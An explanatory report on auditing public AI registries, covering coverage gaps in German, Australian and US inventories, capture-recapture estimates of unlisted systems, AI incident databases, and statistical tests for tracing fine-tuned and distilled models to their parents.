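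The marketplace's own numbers are more informative about coverage. It opened in January 2025 with 46 working applications. In May 2026 it listed 115 active systems and 205 in planning or retirement, so about 36% of its 320 entries were active. (A footnote in the paper gives the operational share as two-thirds, which doesn't match these counts and is probably the share not in operation.) Agencies take part voluntarily, and Peljto and colleagues conclude that the marketplace mainly helps agencies share knowledge with one another.

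Whether the other 205 entries belong in a register depends on its scope. Lorenz would list only systems that are or have been in use, to keep the register relevant to the public. Other researchers want agencies to register systems before use, so that citizens can object in time. An auditor who counted all 320 entries when comparing the register with a list of working systems would badly overstate its coverage.

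Matching is also harder in Germany, where Lorenz found that the same application sometimes appears on several platforms under different names or with conflicting descriptions. Adding up the platforms' entries would count such an application more than once, and an auditor who searched for one exact name could wrongly declare it missing.

### Why the Australian counts disagree

Since February 2025, an Australian government policy has required non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are mostly departments and agencies, to publish a statement about how they use AI. The policy only encourages corporate entities, which have a separate legal identity, to do the same, and it does not apply to defence or the intelligence community. One statement covers a whole agency, so coverage here means the share of agencies with a statement, however many AI systems each one uses.

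Several groups have tried to measure compliance, with results from 53% to 100%.

The best documented audit comes from ADM+S, a research centre for automated decision-making. When Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair started work on *AI Transparency in Practice* (2026) in August 2025, they found no public list of statements or of the agencies that had to write one. They obtained a list of federal bodies with 224 entries from the information commissioner's office. Three entries were only headings, and some others were roles without their own websites, such as the Attorney-General. The researchers matched 198 entries to websites.

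They then ran an automated search of government websites, which at first recovered the text of only 29 statements, partly because of technical problems with PDFs and pages that load in stages. A refined version returned 110 links. A second search, done agency by agency and partly by hand, found 101. They considered this search more reliable because it tied each statement to a particular body and left out parliament and some courts.

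In November the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, gave Weatherall and colleagues its own list of 92 bodies. The researchers understood the agency to regard all 92 as bound by the policy and compliant. Eleven were not in the researchers' data. Five of those belonged to parliament, which the researchers consider out of scope. For another, the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, they could find neither a website nor a statement, and the government directory lists it as having ceased operations in 2014. The researchers had also found statements from 23 bodies that were not on the agency's list.

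After adding the newcomers, they had 208 bodies and 110 statements. They set aside clear cases such as corporations, defence and the courts, which left 30 bodies that might fall under the policy but for which they could find no statement.

*How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, a tracker from ANU Cybernetics at the Australian National University that checks agency websites daily, gives a much more positive picture. Of the 126 agencies on the Australian Public Service Commission's list, it counts 112 with a statement, 11 exempt and three that have not published yet. A third group, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), counted 174 eligible bodies in November 2025 in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*. They dropped one after a restructuring and found that 101 of the rest had statements and 72 did not.

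| Count | Bodies in the denominator | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Transformation Agency's list | 92 | 92 | 100% |
| ANU Cybernetics, exempt agencies removed | 115 | 112 | 97% |
| Weatherall and colleagues, clear exclusions removed | 140 | 110 | 79% |
| Pan and colleagues | 173 | 101 | 58% |
| Weatherall and colleagues, all bodies | 208 | 110 | 53% |

The three research counts of statements differ by at most 11. Most of the disagreement is in the denominators, which run from 92 to 208. (The 140 in the table adds the 30 doubtful bodies to the 110 with statements, some of which published voluntarily, so it is only a rough figure.)

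ADM+S and the tracker differ most obviously in their starting lists. The tracker took a list of 126 public service agencies and removed 11. ADM+S deliberately took a broader list, because the policy encourages bodies outside the mandate to publish too, and only afterwards asked which of them were bound. It has 30 doubtful cases, including the Reserve Bank of Australia and Creative Australia, while the tracker's "not yet" group has three members. According to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), the Digital Transformation Agency considers all 30 out of scope. Weatherall and colleagues disagree about at least some, and name the Australian Renewable Energy Agency as one that should be bound. An auditor should therefore publish these cases as open rather than unreported, because the researchers and the agency have not agreed on which of them are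 bound.

Pan and colleagues describe their 174 bodies as non-corporate, which is probably wrong for many of them. If it were right, the 72 bodies without a statement would represent a serious failure. Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026) reports that the Department of Finance counted 106 non-corporate and 74 corporate entities for a different AI duty in July 2026. Government bodies are created and abolished, but a drop from 174 eligible non-corporate bodies to 106 in eight months is hard to explain. If the 174 include corporate entities, many of the 72 had no duty to publish, and the 58% publication rate understates compliance among the agencies that did.

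Timing also explains part of the difference. ADM+S searched about six months after the deadline, while the tracker has recorded changes since 11 November 2025 and picks up late statements. Results can change even within a few weeks. Weatherall and colleagues found no statement from the Bureau of Meteorology in October but found one in November. The bureau had switched to a new website on 22 October, and the researchers suspect the statement was on the test version of the new site all along.

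Even when a high share of agencies publish statements, most questions about individual systems remain unanswered. Weatherall and colleagues could not tell from five of the 110 statements whether the agency was using AI. Another 19 repeated or paraphrased the official instructions. The Treasury, for instance, ruled out any AI that people deal with directly, or that affects them significantly, "without human intervention". This could mean that the public never deals directly with the Treasury's AI, that its effects are minor, or that they are significant but a person steps in. An auditor who found a contract for a particular Treasury system could not use the statement to confirm that system or rule it out.

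### Entries in the wrong category

Finding misclassified systems requires a different kind of evidence, because they are already in the registry. The American federal inventories, in which agencies record their own uses of AI, are a good place to look for misclassification because they are large and agencies are asked to mark the uses that matter most.

The inventories grew from roughly 700 entries to 2,133. Agencies certainly adopted more AI, but better reporting or splitting one broad entry into several could also have contributed to the threefold increase, so coverage might have risen, fallen or stayed the same. The inventories also leave out classified and sensitive uses, so a missing surveillance tool may be exempt, and the total is not a count of every AI system the government runs.

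The "high-impact" label generally applies when an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The Department of Health and Human Services gave this label to two of nearly 450 uses, or about 0.4%. That is surprisingly low for a department that deals with medicine and public benefits, and an auditor should ask why.

A low share of labelled systems doesn't prove that a department has made an error. The label depends on what a system does in a decision, and a department may run hundreds of tools that sort documents, write code or help with research. Suppose two departments apply the same standard, and 1% of office tools and 40% of tools for individual casework deserve the label. The first, with 400 office tools and 50 casework tools, would label 24 of 450, or about 5%. The second, with 100 of each, would label 41 of 200, or about 21%.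 Comparing only these shares would suggest that the first department was hiding something, when the difference comes from its higher proportion of office tools.

An auditor can make the comparison fairer by limiting it to similar tools, such as those that help decide who receives a benefit. If one department marks nearly all of these and another marks none, the mix of tools no longer explains the difference. The departments may still use similar tools differently, for example if one treats a score as decisive and the other treats it as background.

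To find actual errors, someone has to read entries. The auditor could draw a random sample of the unmarked ones and have two people classify each independently, using the official definition and without seeing the department's answer. Suppose they read 100 out of 450 and agree that six should have carried the label. The best estimate would be about 27 mislabelled entries among the 450, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 56. Some entries may describe the tool too vaguely to classify, and for those the auditor would have to check contracts or impact assessments.

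### Do registries give false assurance?

Critics argue that a register can do harm by making oversight look better than it is. Peljto and colleagues trace this criticism to Cath and Jansen (2022), who studied the registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki, the first two cities to publish them. These registers listed mostly uncontroversial municipal uses and left out sensitive ones such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Cath and Jansen call the result "ethics theater", meaning visible measures with little substance. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, in work on the EU's AI Act, also object that the organisation that discloses a system controls what others see of it. In most registers, the agency that uses a system writes the entry, and nobody outside the agency has to verify it.

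Nieuwenhuizen's Dutch study gives these criticisms some support. Oversight authorities and civil society groups told her that the register's information was of limited use to them. Their views count for more than a casual visitor's because they are best placed to act on an entry. Only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the same study, in which Nieuwenhuizen found that filing an entry makes civil servants think about whether a system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks. She calls registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Peljto and colleagues report that van Vliet and colleagues found much the same in six case studies at Dutch public organisations. A register may improve how an agency runs its systems even if hardly anyone reads it.

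These findings are compatible, since the critics are mostly talking about outsiders and the defence rests on what happens inside agencies. But registration can only discipline an agency that registers, and more than half of the Dutch municipalities had not. The agencies that skip it may well be the ones that have thought least about their systems. A count of how often agencies changed or abandoned a system because of what they found while filling in the form would be stronger evidence of this benefit than officials' reflection alone.

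How far the discipline reaches probably depends on enforcement. Britain ties funding to registration, so a team has to consider registration before it spends the money. Weatherall and colleagues point out that Australia's policy and standard set no consequences for non-compliance, and that courts are unlikely to enforce them. Many Australian agencies published statements anyway, so publicity and peer pressure evidently have some effect, though they did less to make the statements informative.

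The danger of false assurance is greatest where a register claims more than it can support. Germany's marketplace describes itself as a central transparency register that aims to give a comprehensive overview, yet no agency has to use it. A front-page notice that participation is voluntary, with an estimate of how many agencies have taken part, would be easy to add and would correct most of the false impression. For registers like those of Amsterdam and Helsinki, an audit should report coverage of high-stakes uses separately from the overall share, because a city could list 95 of its 100 systems and leave out the five that decide whom to investigate for fraud.

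## Estimating how many systems are missing

An audit can only count systems that left a trace somewhere. *Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between two or more incomplete lists of the same population to estimate how many systems are on none of them.

*On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces the idea to John Graunt, who used something similar to estimate London's population in 1661. Biologists later used it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many marked fish turned up in the next. Statisticians who work with lists of people usually call the method multiple systems estimation.

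### Two lists

In a hypothetical example, a registry lists 120 systems. An independent search finds 80 systems, and 40 of them, or half, are in the registry. If the search was equally likely to find registered and unregistered systems, the registry's 120 systems should also be about half of all systems, so there are about 240.

In general, the registry's coverage is n1/N, where n1 is the number of systems it lists and N is the unknown total. Its share of the search's findings is m/n2, where n2 is the number the search found and m is the number on both lists. Setting the two shares equal gives

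N = n1 × n2 / m.

This formula tends to run high when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer if there is no overlap. Chapman's correction fixes both problems by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result:

The number of systems missing from two registries can be estimated from their overlap, assuming that being listed in one doesn't affect a system's chance of being listed in the other. If one registry lists n1 = 120 systems, the other lists n2 = 80, and m = 40 appear in both, the estimated total is N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 121 × 81 / 41 − 1 ≈ 238. The registries list 160 distinct systems between them, so about 78 are missing from both.

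The two lists contain 120 + 80 − 40 = 160 different systems, so about 78 of the estimated 238 are on neither. The registry covers 120, or about half of the estimated total.

The correction makes little difference here but matters more when the overlap is smaller. Böhning and van der Heijden (2015), in *Some general points regarding Ledberg and Wennberg*, simulated a population of 1,000 in which only about 30 members were on both lists. Over 1,000 runs, estimates from the uncorrected formula averaged 1,021 and those from Chapman's averaged 999.

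### Attaching an interval

The size of the overlap depends partly on luck, so an estimate needs an interval. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which compares two sources of case reports, uses this 95% interval for Chapman's estimate:

N ± 1.96 × √[(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))].

In the invented example, the square root is about 21, which gives an interval of 197 to 279 systems. That would leave between 37 and 119 systems on neither list, and the registry would cover between 43% and 61% of all systems.

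The interval becomes nearly useless when the overlap is very small. Amsterdam has 4 systems in its own register and 41 in the Dutch national one, with 2 appearing in both. From these counts, Chapman's formula gives an estimate of 69 systems, with an interval of 27 to 111. The lower end is impossible because the registers already list 43 different systems. An auditor could raise it to 43, but an estimate based on 2 shared systems would still be little better than a guess.

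Other ways of calculating the interval can also understate the uncertainty. *The Exact Hypergeometric Posterior Method for Accurate Inference of Population Size* compared several in 300 random scenarios and found that a logarithmic version of Chapman's interval was systematically too narrow. All of these intervals account only for chance variation, so the true number can lie far outside them if, for example, the lists are not independent.

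### Three or more lists

A third list can help show whether two others are independent. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* compared three sources of breast cancer cases in pairs and got estimates of 766, 814 and 958 total cases. The highest estimate came from comparing screening records with records of meetings where doctors discussed cases. Using the third source, a pathology registry, the researchers found that these two lists overlapped less than independent lists would, with an odds ratio of 0.52 (independence would give 1). They then merged the two lists and compared the result with the pathology registry, which gave an estimate of 803.

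Three lists sort the population into eight groups, seven of which the auditor can count. In another invented example, the groups are as follows.

| Lists that contain the system | Systems |
|---|---|
| A only | 40 |
| B only | 30 |
| C only | 20 |
| A and B | 15 |
| A and C | 9 |
| B and C | 6 |
| A, B and C | 10 |
| None | Unknown |

A *log-linear model* predicts the missing count from the other seven. It expresses the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms: one for the overall level, one for each list's coverage, and optionally one for each pair of lists, to account for the pair sharing more or fewer systems than chance would predict. An auditor who leaves out the pair terms is assuming that the lists are independent, and the model then estimates that about 60 systems are on no list.

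Among systems on list C, the odds ratio between A and B is (10 × 20) / (9 × 6), or about 3.7, so systems on A are much more likely to be on B. Under the model with all three pair terms, the ratio is the same among systems not on C. If *x* is the number of systems on no list, then (15 × *x*) / (40 × 30) = 3.7, and *x* is about 296.

The seven counts hardly help to choose between 60 and 296. A standard goodness-of-fit test doesn't reject the simpler model (p > 0.1). The larger model fits the counts perfectly, but only because it has as many terms as counts. It also depends on the assumption that systems missing from C follow the same pattern as systems on it. Binette and Steorts quote Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, who found that the link between the unseen group and the observed ones "can neither be learned from data nor tested."

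Chao's estimator asks for less. It gives a lower bound on the number of unseen systems:

((t − 1) / t) × f1² / (2 × f2),

where t is the number of lists, f1 is the number of systems on exactly one list and f2 is the number on exactly two. Many systems on one list and few on two suggest that the lists have only scratched the surface. In the example, t = 3, f1 = 90 and f2 = 30, so the bound is (2/3) × 8,100 / 60 = 90.

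| Method | Systems on no list | All systems |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear model, independent lists | 60 | 190 |
| Chao's bound | At least 90 | At least 220 |
| Log-linear model, every pair linked | 296 | 426 |

Chao's formula is right on average in a large population if every system has the same chance of being on every list. If some systems are harder to find than others, the true number is higher than the estimate. Böhning and van der Heijden simulated 200 people, half with a 30% chance of appearing on each list and half with a 5% chance. The estimate fell short by 54 people with five lists and by 34 with ten.

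Because the estimated number of unseen systems is a minimum, the three lists together cover at most 130 of 220 systems, or 59%. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) uses the estimator in the same way to judge how complete a catalogue of liturgical chants is.

The bound is still too high when one list is much longer than another, even if the lists are independent. For the registry of 120 and the search of 80, it gives 90 unseen systems, while the uncorrected two-list formula gives 80. The bound is also too high if being on one list makes a system less likely to be on another.

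### When the assumptions fail

The estimate comes out too low when the two lists share sources. Suppose 300 systems exist, and the registry lists 120 while the search finds 80. If the lists are independent, they should share about 32 systems. If the searchers took some of their leads from the registry, the lists might share 40, and the uncorrected formula would give 240. In Böhning and van der Heijden's simulations of a population of 1,000, estimates from lists that depended on each other in this way averaged 834, 625 and 464 in three settings.

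This kind of dependence is common in health data. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis often also report it to other databases. The review recommends using at least three sources.

Lists that tend to exclude each other's systems make the estimate too high. China keeps one list of AI services and another of apps that call a model already on file, and the two should barely overlap even if both are complete. Applying the formula to them would produce an enormous and meaningless estimate of missing services.

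The two-list formula assumes that every system has the same chance of being on a given list. Suppose instead that 100 prominent systems each have an 80% chance of being on each list, independently, and 200 obscure ones have a 10% chance. Each list will contain about 100 systems, and the two will share about 66, nearly all of them prominent. The formula gives a total of 152, about half the true 300. Binette and Steorts show that in large populations the two-list estimate is never too high when the same trait makes a system easy or hard to find on both lists.

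If the auditor can tell which systems are prominent, estimating the groups separately gives the correct figures, 100 and 200. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* took this approach. It compared its two sources by sex, age, season, place and region, and made separate estimates where the sources differed significantly.

Adding more lists has limited benefit. With three or more, the estimate can be too high or too low. Binette and Steorts modelled a population in which three-quarters of the members were on no list, and found that fairly mild differences in how easy people were to find cut the estimate by about half. Adding a third list reduced the error noticeably, but going from three to six made almost no difference.

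One list can be more likely to include some systems than others without biasing the estimate, as long as the other list is equally likely to include every system. An auditor could therefore make the second list by choosing government offices at random and recording every system in them, even if the registry is more likely to include prominent systems.

**Correct matching.** If the auditor fails to recognise 10 of the 40 shared systems in the original example, the overlap falls to 30 and Chapman's estimate rises from 238 to 315. If the auditor wrongly matches 10 pairs of different systems, the overlap rises to 50 and the estimate falls to 191. Small matching errors change the estimate a lot because the overlap is usually the smallest of the three counts. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) proposes a way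 to estimate matching accuracy without having staff check pairs of records by hand.

The formula assumes that the same systems exist when both lists are made. Suppose there are 200 systems in January, and by July 40 have closed and 40 new ones have opened, so there are still 200. If one list catches half of the January systems and another independently catches half of the July systems, each has 100 entries. Only the 160 systems that existed on both dates can appear on both lists, and a quarter of them, or 40, are expected to. Multiplying the list sizes and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of 250 instead of 200. If systems only open, the estimate is correct for July but too high for January. If they only close, it is correct for January but too high for July.

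Fishery researchers deal with this by taking the second sample the next day and, if they can, stringing nets across the stream, according to *Reducing effects of dispersal on the bias of 2-sample mark-recapture estimators*. An auditor can instead choose one date and remove every system that was not in use on that date. If 20 of the registry's 120 entries described retired systems that the search did not find, removing them would lower Chapman's estimate from 238 to 199.

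### Systems that no list can reach

If the original example also includes 160 secret systems that companies run internally and tell nobody about, neither the registry nor the search can find them. The registry still lists 120 systems, the search still finds 80, and the overlap is still 40. Chapman's estimate therefore stays at 238, with the same interval of 197 to 279, although the true total is now about 398. The registry's coverage falls from 50% to 30%, but this drop can't be detected from the data.

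More searching of the same kind would narrow the interval around 238 without correcting the estimate, so the wrong answer would look more certain. It would still miss systems like Juniper, the invented coding model that only its own laboratory uses.

An estimate from overlapping lists covers only systems that had some chance of appearing on the lists. An auditor should say which systems those are, for example "AI tools that central government departments bought or mentioned in public". To learn anything about the rest, the auditor needs a source with a different kind of access, such as an inspection or a whistleblower.

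### The dispute over hidden populations

Statisticians have argued about these assumptions for nearly two centuries. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet advocated the method for censuses, then abandoned it after de Keverberg questioned its assumptions. In 1999 Cormack wrote that many epidemiological studies "give estimates which are not scientifically justified by the underlying data." Binette and Steorts say that almost the same argument recurred in 2019, when Whitehead and colleagues criticised estimates of the number of modern slavery victims and the researchers behind key studies defended them.

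The best-known of these estimates is the British government's figure of 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013. The government used it in the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. Police, local authorities, charities and others had recorded 2,744 people, so about three-quarters of the estimated victims were on no list. Only 221 of the recorded people were on more than one list in the five-list version of the data.

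Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, re-examined this estimate, which he had produced himself. He found that a small proportion of the possible models give rather different answers, and that other ways of choosing a model may select one of those. Binette and Steorts tested a method that adds links between lists when they pass a test of statistical significance. Making the threshold very slightly stricter than 0.02 widened the interval for Britain from 10,000 to 15,000 victims to 10,000 to 30,000.

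The lists may also not be independent. Organisations may refer victims to one another, which would make the estimate too low. Being found by one organisation may keep a person from reaching the others, which would make the estimate too high.

Defenders of the method reply that ignoring unrecorded victims is a worse choice than estimating how many there are. *All is Not Lost with Incomplete Datasets*, from the human rights statisticians at HRDAG, argues that leaving them out risks misstating the impact of violence. Ordinary surveys often can't reach victims of slavery, so overlapping lists may be the only way to estimate their number.

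Binette and Steorts tested the method by treating everyone on one list as a complete population of known size, then estimating that size from the other lists. For example, British local authorities had recorded 94 people, 40 of whom also appeared on other lists, and the task was to estimate the 94 from those 40. They repeated this for 11 lists from three countries, using four estimation methods. The typical estimate was 14% to 39% too low, depending on the method, and the 95% intervals contained the true number between 60% and 90% of the time.

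They call these results highly encouraging, which seems a little generous. By design, the test included only people who were on at least one list, so it left out those who are hardest to find, as Binette and Steorts acknowledge. Still, the lower ends of the intervals were below the true number in almost every case, which suggests that the method is better at setting a minimum than at giving a precise total. The critics seem right that a range of 10,000 to 13,000 is too narrow.

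The same objection probably applies to AI registries. A company that hides a system from a regulator has reason to hide it from journalists too, so the same systems will tend to be missing from both lists. An auditor can more safely present the estimate as a rough minimum than as a total, provided that being on one list doesn't make a system less likely to be on the other.

### Has anyone used it on AI?

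Searches in 2026 found no published study that used overlapping lists to estimate the number of AI systems, models or incidents, although one may exist.

The closest study found, Lütje's *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), uses a different method. It estimates how many separate runs of AI agents wrote to a German software developers' wiki during an evaluation that OpenAI later acknowledged. The evaluation gave each run a made-up calendar date, and many agents put the date in their usernames. Lütje counted 332 different dates. If each run's date is drawn at random from 365, about 876 runs would be expected to produce that many different dates. The 95% interval is roughly 780 to 1,000, but other ways of reconstructing the runs gave 800 to 1,400. Lütje used Chao's estimator only to check whether it would recover the known number of possible dates, 365, and it returned 365.3.

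Other studies correct AI incident counts by assuming how many incidents the counts miss. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) sorts language-model incidents into 20 categories. For 16 of them, no one had measured recall in one part of the data, so the paper assumes it was probably around 1%. If recall is 1%, each correctly recorded incident represents 100 real ones, but if it is 2%, each represents 50. Estimating recall from the overlap between two good lists would at least base the figure on evidence.

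Two obvious candidates are the AI Incident Database, which collects reports from contributors, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), they define incidents slightly differently, so an auditor would first have to limit both to events that meet one definition. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that both take incidents from news articles, so a widely reported failure is likely to be in both and an unreported one in neither. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. The shared reliance on news and the uneven coverage would probably both make the estimate too low.

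Matching records between the lists would also take work. Heute's *Wenn KI versagt* describes a new platform that combines 25,824 records from seven collections, including these two, and warns that several records may describe the same event. If an auditor missed a match because the two lists described an event in different words, the estimate would be too high, which could hide the effect of the shared news sources.

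*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, does not estimate how many failures it is missing. It states that its counts don't measure how often failures occur or how common they are, partly because a single research site supplies the largest block of its records. Estimating the unreported failures would solve only part of that problem because, as Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, a failure rate also requires the number of times people used the systems. That number is unknown for nearly every kind of AI except self-driving cars.

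## Tracing fine-tuned, merged and distilled models

A registry can list a model but miss many others that developers have made from it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family tree of IBM's open language model Granite 3.1 and found 146 descendants on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. The tree had five generations, and outside developers contributed many of the descendants.

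A *derivative model* is one that a developer makes from another by fine-tuning, merging, compression or training on its outputs. An auditor has to find out which models belong to the Granite tree, whether a registry counts it as one family or as 147 versions.

### How one model becomes another

In *fine-tuning*, a developer continues training a finished model on new data, usually far less than the original training used. This changes the weights, mostly by small amounts. A variant that needs less compute leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small file of extra weights, called an adapter. Either method can change the model's behaviour a great deal, especially on the subjects in the new data.

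*Merging* combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. The merged model has more than one parent and may show some of the abilities of each. *Quantisation* rounds a model's weights so that it needs less memory. The quantised model usually behaves much like the original, but its file is different.

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can differ in size and design, and none of its weights need to come from the teacher.

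A name is weak evidence of descent, because whoever uploads the new model chooses what to call it. A *file hash*, a short code computed from a file's contents, is reliable only for exact copies. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so none of the four processes leaves a model file that matches the original's. (An adapter may come with an untouched copy of the original, which would still match, but the adapter itself would not.)

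If a developer declares a model's parent, that record still identifies the parent after any of these changes. Laufer and colleagues' family trees use four kinds of declared link: fine-tune, adapter, quantisation and merge. They don't include distillation, so the developer of a student model would probably have to name the teacher model in the free-text description.

### How many models name a parent

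Hugging Face hosted over 300,000 models in August 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) puts the total at 555,755 by 18 March 2024. Laufer and colleagues counted 1.86 million in their 2025 snapshot, the most recent count found. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) puts growth at more than 100,000 models a month. Projected at that rate, the site would have held about 3.3 million models by October 2026.

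Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models name a parent. The share among derivative models is higher, because some of the models that don't name a parent are originals with none to name. If 30 of every 100 models name a parent, then 37.5% of derivatives are traceable if there are 80 of them, and 75% if there are only 40. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because undeclared derivatives are hard to count.

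The two groups disagree about documentation more generally. Horwitz and colleagues report that over 60% of models have none (over 50% in another passage), while Laufer and colleagues found a description page for 67%. Different dates or definitions may explain this. Some of these pages contain little information. The shortest was 11 characters long, and about 30% of derivative models had a page labeled as automatically generated.

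An auditor can't tell what each model is for from a family tree alone, even a correct one. Laufer and colleagues found that a child's listed task differed from its parent's in 23% of cases, and its licence in 15%. A registry that copied the parent's category to every descendant would misfile many of them. The trees in Laufer and colleagues' study also include only declared links, and they put different sizes of a company's model in separate families.

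### Testing descent with the weights

An auditor who suspects an undeclared link between two models can compare them directly. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this when both sets of weights are available. They call two models independent if each began training from its own random weights, even if they later trained on the same data.

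Their test uses the order of a model's *hidden units*, the thousands of small components inside each layer. The order is an accident of the random starting weights, and ordinary fine-tuning preserves it. Unit 500 of a fine-tuned model should therefore still resemble unit 500 of the original, whereas in an unrelated model it should resemble that unit no more than any other. For two models with the same design, the test works as follows:

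1. Take the weights of the same layer in both models.
2. Measure how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other, then find the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity.
3. Check how closely the pairing follows the original order, and calculate a *p-value*, the probability of so orderly a pairing if the models were independent.
4. Repeat this for every layer and combine the p-values.

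In a toy layer with four units, the units of two unrelated models would pair up in perfect order by chance one time in 24. With ten units, the chance falls to about one in 3.6 million.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama-7B, which form 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. The 141 independent pairs should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a cut-off of 0.05 would wrongly flag about seven of them. An auditor can avoid nearly all of these false alarms by using a much stricter cut-off, which would still catch the related pairs.

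The test also identified Llemma, a mathematics model, as a derivative of Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens of further training. It linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2-70B.

Shared training data doesn't seem to cause false positives in the test. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random weights and compared them at four stages with four versions of the test. Fifteen of the 16 p-values were above 0.05 and one was 0.027, which is about what chance would produce.

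Some changes to a model's internals defeat this test without changing the model's answers, so the researchers built a second one. It matches the two models' units twice, using two sets of weights that must keep the units in the same order for the layer to work, and checks whether the matches agree. This test has no proven error rate, but it separated related and independent pairs as cleanly as the first. It still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained parts of a descendant from scratch, one layer at a time. It can also compare models of different designs, and it traced individual layers of Llama 3.2-3B to the larger model that Meta cut down to make it.

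Neither test can distinguish a parent model from a sibling. Vicuna 1.5 and Orca 2 both descend from Llama 2, so comparing them would show that they are related but not that they share a parent. Release dates and documentation may establish which model descends from the other.

### Testing descent from outputs alone

Many commercial models are available only through a website or API, so outsiders can't see their weights. They can compare the models' answers instead, but raw similarity can be misleading about whether one model descends from another. When Zhu and colleagues measured how far other models' predictions differed from Llama 2's, CodeLlama, which was built from Llama 2, differed more than two unrelated models did.

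Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing the suspected parent with *control models*, which have similar abilities but are known not to be ancestors of the model under test. The procedure is:

1. Write many short random prompts, leaving out those with an obvious next word.
2. Put the same prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and the controls, and record the first token of each answer.
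3. Calculate how often the suspect agrees with the possible parent, and how often it agrees with each control.
4. Conclude that the suspect is a descendant only if it agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control.

The last step includes a correction for multiple comparisons. With three controls, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05.

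In a hypothetical example, a suspect model agrees with a possible parent on 420 of 1,000 prompts, and with three controls on 350, 310 and 290. The gap to the closest control is 7 percentage points, with a p-value of about 0.0006, so the test is positive for descent. If the closest control had agreed on 400 prompts, the gap would be 2 points and the p-value about 0.18, and the test would be negative. The suspect agrees with the possible parent on 42% of prompts in both cases, so the result depends on the choice of controls.

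Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections of models from Hugging Face. One has 100 derivatives of 10 originals, with 1 to 4 billion parameters each, and the other has 383 derivatives of 57 originals, all below 1 billion. The method had to identify the right parent among all the originals. *Precision* in the table is the share of positive results that were correct.

| Prompts per model | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
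|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, recall was 89% for the larger models and 82% for the smaller ones. More prompts raise recall because they expose fainter similarities, but some of these are unrelated to descent, so precision falls. Recall couldn't rise much further, because the true parent was the most similar model in only 93% of cases in the first collection and 89% in the second. Using 500 prompts on which the known models disagree gave about the same accuracy as using 3,000 random ones.

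Poor controls harm results more than too few prompts do. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and coding models. Even unrelated coding models will resemble each other more than they resemble four general chatbots. An auditor should therefore choose controls from the same field as the suspected parent.

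Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody has tried to disguise the suspect model, and they expect some real descendants to go undetected after heavy retraining. The models they tested were small by commercial standards, so the error rates may not hold for the largest systems.

If an auditor knows a test's error rates, they can correct a count of undeclared derivatives. Suppose a test with 85% recall and a 2% false-positive rate flags 200 of 1,000 models that name no parent. If *d* is the share that really are derivatives, then

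0.85*d* + 0.02(1 − *d*) = 0.20,

which gives *d* ≈ 0.217, or about 217 models. The flagged models include about 16 false alarms, while about 33 real derivatives went unflagged. The correction works only if the error rates apply to the models under test, and benchmark rates from popular, well-documented models may not.

### Searching among many possible parents

An auditor who doesn't know which parent model to suspect has to check many candidates, and each one adds to the risk of a false link. If a test has an independent 2% chance of wrongly linking a model to each unrelated candidate, the chance of at least one false link is about 10% with five such candidates and 64% with 50.

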